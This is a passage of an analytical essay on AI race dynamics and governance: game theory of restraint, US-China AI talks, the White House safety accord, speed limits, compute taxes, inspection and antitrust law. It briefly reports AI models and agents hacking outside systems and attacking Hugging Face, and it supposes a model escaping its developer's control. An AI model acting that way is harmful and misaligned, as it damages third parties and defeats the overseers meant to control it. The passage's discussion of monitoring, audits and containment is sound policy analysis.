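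Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but leave open whether anyone should adopt it. If companies protected their computers well enough to defeat covert sabotage, only military attacks would remain, and one side might fire on a data centre after misjudging what it contained. Sabotage also couldn't stop researchers from finding better training methods. At best it would delay AI development, and it would carry a risk of nuclear war that nobody can estimate well.

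### Which game are the states playing?

By the rule that Askell and colleagues apply to firms, a state should hold back when

*p* × (both hold back − race alone) > (1 − *p*) × (both race − hold back alone)

where *p* is the chance that its rival will hold back. In the last row of the table, this means 2*p* > 1 − *p*, so a one-in-three chance is enough.

The same formula shows why beliefs about catastrophe matter. If a government thought a race would probably kill everyone, and so valued a race at −1, below the 0 it would get from letting its rival win, it would hold back whatever its rival did, provided the other numbers in the last row stayed the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, but they leave this out of their numbers. Most people would surely prefer foreign domination to extinction, but they disagree about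 how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and the risk of domination at 50 percent will still want to race.

Statements by American officials fit both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. Bessent's argument about China, taken literally, belongs to an assurance game, because it implies that America could pause if China did. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That reason would still apply if China stopped. A government that reasons this way is, by its own account, in a prisoner's dilemma, and better information about China would not change its choice.

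China's preferences are harder to judge. Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China may want mutual restraint. But a state that is behind also gains from slowing the leader, just as a leading company gains from a rule that preserves its position, so China might instead be urging safeguards in order to catch up.

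### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first discussed AI under Trump at a summit in May 2026 and did so again in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published almost the same two commitments. China's list calls the technology AI, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

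Much of what officials have claimed since then has a weaker basis.

| Subject | Basis |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Written by both governments in September |
| Channel for incidents | Written by both governments in September |
| Keeping AI under human control | Written in China's November account, as Xi's proposal |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Bessent's prepared remarks of 10 November, as an expectation |
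| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent's television interview of 20 November |

The last item would be the most important if it were firm. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's official account, by Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, doesn't mention this. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement from the same meeting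 but gives no terms.

None of this limits how fast companies may develop AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. The rule about military decisions would limit one use of AI, much as Anthropic's contracts did, and a developer could obey it while still developing AI as fast as possible.

The incident channel could still help. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and Beijing warned Washington, the two governments would share information about the danger that they might otherwise have withheld. But two weeks before the end of November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). News of accidents also reveals little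 about the speed of development, which Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to observe before they can restrain each other.

An exchange of testing methods might do more in the long run, because it could give the two countries a shared idea of what is too dangerous. Neither government appears to have published an account of the November exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle a tariff truce.

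## Which rules would make restraint compatible with profit?

A rule can make restraint profitable by changing what a developer gains when it goes faster. In an earlier example, two developers each gained 5 by training a new model, whatever the other did, so both trained and ended up with 35 instead of 50. Suppose a law makes each of them publish a yearly safety report that costs 1. Each still gains 5 by training, so both train and end up with 34. If the law instead charges 6 for a new training run, each would lose 1 by training. Both therefore hold back, keep their 50 and pay no charge.

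The tax on automated tasks passes this test for firms that replace workers, and so does Tan's liability for the developer that deploys first. The rules already in force for AI developers mostly resemble the safety report. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, and the European Union's AI Act require the largest developers to assess risks, take precautions and report serious incidents, but neither law limits how fast they develop AI.

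### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control.

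1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal teams and the auditors.

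The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty, and auditors don't have to publish what they find. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

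On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, they might have ignored warnings from a second internal team too. An independent board committee could do more, because a board can fire executives.

None of the four layers limits speed. Gan calculates how much they could still reduce the danger by making developers do more safety work. Racing developers would partly offset that reduction by doing more capability research.

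| Computing power for safety | Computing power for capability research in a race | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

The last row leaves no computing power for customers, so real companies could not go that far. Even in that row, five times as much safety work reduces the danger much less than a common rule on speed would with no extra safety work. The model leaves out the monitoring itself, so an auditor who caught a dangerous AI model in time could do more good than the table suggests.

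### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wrote in November that the accord had advocated steps similar to Anthropic's own, and he outlined a law that would go further. The proposed law rests on five principles, which affect a developer's incentives very differently.

| Principle | Would it change what a developer gains from speed? |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | Only if a bad assessment can block a model |
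| Testing and auditing | Only if a failed test can block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Not directly, but they could help enforce a limit |
| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | Yes |
| Pacing the frontier | Yes |

Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which is a speed limit of the fourth kind. A developer that finished a new model first would have to wait that long before using it to build the next one, so finishing first would be worth a little less.

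Pacing could reduce the risk much more, depending on how strict the limit is. In Gan's calculations, requiring all three developers to keep their research below 10 percent of their computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 52 percent. A 5 percent limit lowers it to 40 percent.

A government could also limit risk instead of research. The AI Futures Project has proposed a *safety-case regime*, in which independent assessors estimate the risk that each company creates and the government caps it. In the group's worked example, which Gan uses, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Under such a cap, a developer could move faster by making its models safer, so safety research would earn money. But the cap would depend on accurate estimates, and nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Developers would also have a strong financial incentive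 to persuade the assessors that their models were safe.

Congress has been considering narrower rules. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, wanted to add requirements for containing AI to a bill called the FRONTIER Act, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Better containment would make research safer and probably a little more expensive, but developers would have almost as much reason to hurry as before.

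### Charging for speed

A government could instead let developers choose their own speed and charge them for it. Gan's formulas imply that three rivals would choose the pace of the common rule if each paid about 2.7 percent of its value for every month sooner it finished. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $27 billion a month. The government could return the money in payments that didn't depend on a company's own speed, which would leave the developers much richer than if they had raced.

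Nobody could collect exactly this charge, because nobody knows when a developer would otherwise have finished. Computing power is easier to measure. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a theoretical paper by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, examines the price of computing power when competing developers divide their spending between safety and performance. If the developers are alike, a higher price makes AI safer only when performance grows faster with spending than safety does.

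Suppose doubling a developer's computing power doubles its performance but improves its safety by only 41 percent. If a tax halves the computing power developers can afford, performance halves, but safety falls by just 29 percent. If extra computing power instead improved safety more than performance, the same tax would make AI more dangerous.

A charge may also have no effect until it is high enough to stop development altogether. The developer with costs of 8*x*² and revenue of 10*x*³ could make a profit of 2 by going to the frontier. If a tax raised its costs by 20 percent, that profit would fall to 0.40, but the developer would still go to the frontier. If the increase were 30 percent, it would lose money at every level of development and never start. A government that slightly misjudged the developer's revenue could therefore get either no restraint or a complete halt.

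Jensen and colleagues also modelled subsidies, and found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. In their model, subsidising a developer much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually helps too, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes AI less safe. A government would find that distinction hard to apply, since the leaders of several companies already claim to be the careful ones. It would also have to accept the concentration of power from giving one company a commanding lead.

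### What an inspector would have to see

Any limit on speed gives each developer a reason to cheat. On Gan's figures, a developer that returned to full speed while its two rivals obeyed the limit would gain about 40 percent. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, that would be $700 billion. If inspectors had a 50 percent chance of catching it, only a fine of more than $1.4 trillion would deter it.

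Existing penalties are tiny by comparison. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Inspectors who can stop a forbidden training run in its first weeks would deter cheating much better than any plausible fine, because the developer would have gained very little by then.

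To enforce a limit on research, inspectors would need to know:

- how many chips the company owns or rents, including those in other countries
- whether each large computing job serves customers, trains a stronger model or supports safety research
- how capable the company's unreleased models are
- which models its researchers use to help build the next ones

Counting chips is the easiest of these tasks, because large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Working out what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check the developer's account of its training runs.

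Even a perfect record of every computing job would not settle whether a company had followed the rules. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could label much of its ordinary research as safety work. A researcher could also discover a better training method with very little computing power. Inspectors would therefore need to read internal research and talk to staff. An evaluator with an employee's access could do this, but an auditor who visits once a year probably could not. The evaluator would also have to report quickly, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model a few months of secrecy can undo restraint.

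A government might be better placed than a private evaluator to do some of this work. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence that no company can match. The blueprint proposes tests for severe risks, outside audits and a procurement gate, which ties government contracts to meeting the requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these depend on steps that OpenAI doesn't spell out. For example, an auditor cannot fail a model until someone has decided what counts as failure. The procurement gate would at least affect revenue, but a developer with few government customers could ignore it.

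### Safety agreements and cartels

Without a legal limit on development speed, developers could try to agree on one themselves. But if the two developers in the first example agreed to skip the next model, each would earn 50 rather than 35, and their customers would never get the better model. Such an agreement would work much like a cartel, although cartels usually limit how much their members sell rather than how good their products become.

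Companies will want to join an agreement to restrain AI development only if it leaves them richer than a race would. A competition authority therefore cannot tell from their higher profits whether they have prevented a disaster or merely exploited their customers.

Unlike an ordinary cartel, a limit on research frees computing power for serving customers, who might get cheaper or faster access to existing models while they wait for better ones. Gan thinks this is a reason to treat agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. But Gan's model contains no prices, so it cannot show that customers would gain, and executives who meet to discuss research could also discuss what to charge.

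In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They argue that the agreement amounts to price-fixing, because subscribers were paying for technology that the companies had conspired to hold back. According to *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026), they say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. They also cite the July petition by the companies' employees.

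The case looks weak based on what is publicly known. Several executives said they liked an idea, but they announced no common limit, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since delayed their models at different times and for their own reasons. The suit could still discourage cooperation, because American courts can award three times customers' damages and a company's lawyers may advise its executives to stop discussing the subject with rivals.

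### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright, but they judge many other agreements by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies this rule to qualifying joint research ventures and to standard-setting. So developers can probably share information about security flaws or agree on how to test a model. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

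A promise to slow down is riskier. In 1978 a professional society argued before the Supreme Court that it had forbidden engineers to compete on price because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because antitrust law assumes that competition is good and does not let competitors decide otherwise. Developers who argued that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a very similar case.

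American law does not, however, forbid companies from acting alike if they haven't agreed to. If OpenAI saw Anthropic slow down and independently decided to do the same, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it probably wouldn't break the law. But firms in that model know exactly how their rivals will respond. Real executives don't, so they would want to talk to their rivals first, and those conversations could be used as evidence of a conspiracy.

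The EU's rules are at least as strict. Article 101 of the EU treaty specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the companies had not fixed prices. AI developers who agreed to hold back their technology would claim to be protecting the public, unlike the carmakers, whose agreement held back a technology that would have done so, but they would still be limiting technical development.

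The treaty allows an exception if an agreement improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and preserves real competition. A short pause to fix a shared security flaw might qualify. A delay of several years would be much harder to defend, since developers would have to prove the size of a danger they cannot measure. The Commission's 2023 guidelines cover cooperation between rivals on standards and environmental goals, but have no chapter on AI safety. The maximum EU fine for a cartel is 10 percent of worldwide turnover, so a company could be fined more than three times as much for agreeing to slow down as for breaking the AI Act's safety rules.

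### Whether developers need an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 senators had at one point secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to ensure that antitrust law does not deter legitimate work on security risks. Protecting that work would not by itself allow companies to agree on how fast to develop AI.

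Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter* stating whether the department would challenge a plan. Such a letter could reassure companies that want to agree on a test, but it would not stop a private lawsuit. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that harmed competition. Another opposed weighing safety against competition at all, arguing that antitrust agencies lack the expertise and that other political goals would soon enter the analysis.

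One expert said the better remedy is to regulate developers in advance, because they have shown that they will not restrain themselves. This remedy fits the economics best because a legal limit on the speed of development removes the need for an agreement between competitors. American antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby together for such a limit. They would need an antitrust exemption only for a limit they negotiated themselves.

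Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that request both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His suspicion is understandable, but a company could sincerely want both. If it feared Congress would take years to act, it might want permission to make a temporary agreement with its competitors in the meantime. A sensible exemption would expire after a fixed period, exclude agreements on prices and require a government official to attend the companies' meetings.

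### The charge that leaders want protection

Critics with very different politics think the leading developers want rules mainly to protect themselves. The Trump administration calls their request for an exemption "moat-digging", comparing it to a castle's defences. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Cory Doctorow, a writer who campaigns against technology monopolies, has long argued that warnings about all-powerful AI also advertise the companies that sell it. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who back many start-ups, complain that large companies favour regulation that small ones cannot afford.

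In 2023 Andreessen described the supporters of AI regulation as "Baptists and bootleggers", a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle coined for campaigns to ban the sale of alcohol. Baptists supported a ban on principle, and bootleggers supported it because they sold alcohol illegally. The comparison is fair to Anthropic's critics and perhaps to Anthropic, which could easily be both Baptist and bootlegger. But a company's selfish reason for wanting a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad, because if rules have to be compatible with profit, some company will always profit from them.

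Which rule the company wants matters more. Suppose audits cost every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic would spend less than a thousandth of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half. Such requirements protect large companies. Lawmakers can avoid most of the damage by exempting small firms, as California did in SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

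A limit that applies only at the frontier has the opposite effect. If the leader must work at half speed and a follower six months behind can work at full speed, the follower catches up in a year. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would oppose such a limit and ask for one that slowed every firm equally. Critics could therefore test Amodei's sincerity by asking whether Anthropic would accept a rule that let its smaller competitors catch up.

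Exempting small firms is less dangerous while only rich companies can afford to train the most advanced models. But as training gets cheaper, an exemption based on revenue could let a small company build a model that the law forbids Google to build. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this, but regulators would have to test the model before they knew whether the rule applied.

### Companies and countries outside the rule

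Neither Microsoft nor any Chinese developer signed the White House accord. Gan's formulas allow a rough estimate of how much such gaps in coverage matter. In the table below, developers bound by the rule keep to the common pace, and the others still spend half their computing power on capability research.

| Developers bound by the rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 75% |
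| One | 61% |
| Two | 40% |
| All three | 6% |

Binding the first developer to a rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 14 percentage points, and binding the last lowers it by 34. A rule that covers most of the industry therefore reduces the risk much less than it seems to.

A government can make some outsiders accept a limit by controlling their access to things they need. It could forbid companies to sell AI in its market unless they accept the same limit, or allow chipmakers to supply only data centres that admit inspectors. Nvidia sells to so many developers that a condition on sales of its chips would cover both Microsoft and a new start-up.

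This would work less well on China. Washington already restricts chip exports to China, so it has less left to withhold from a Chinese company that refuses inspection. It could offer better chips in return for inspections, but Amodei wants to keep the controls. Chinese developers with enough customers at home could also do without the American market.

Lawmakers could instead write a limit that lapses if a foreign developer gets too close. Suppose American companies lead by seven months, must move at half speed, and may return to full speed once the lead shrinks to three months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the limit would last about eight months. American companies could accept it without fear of losing first place to China, and diplomats would have that time to negotiate a limit for both countries. If the talks failed, the American limit would end with China closer behind than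 when it began.
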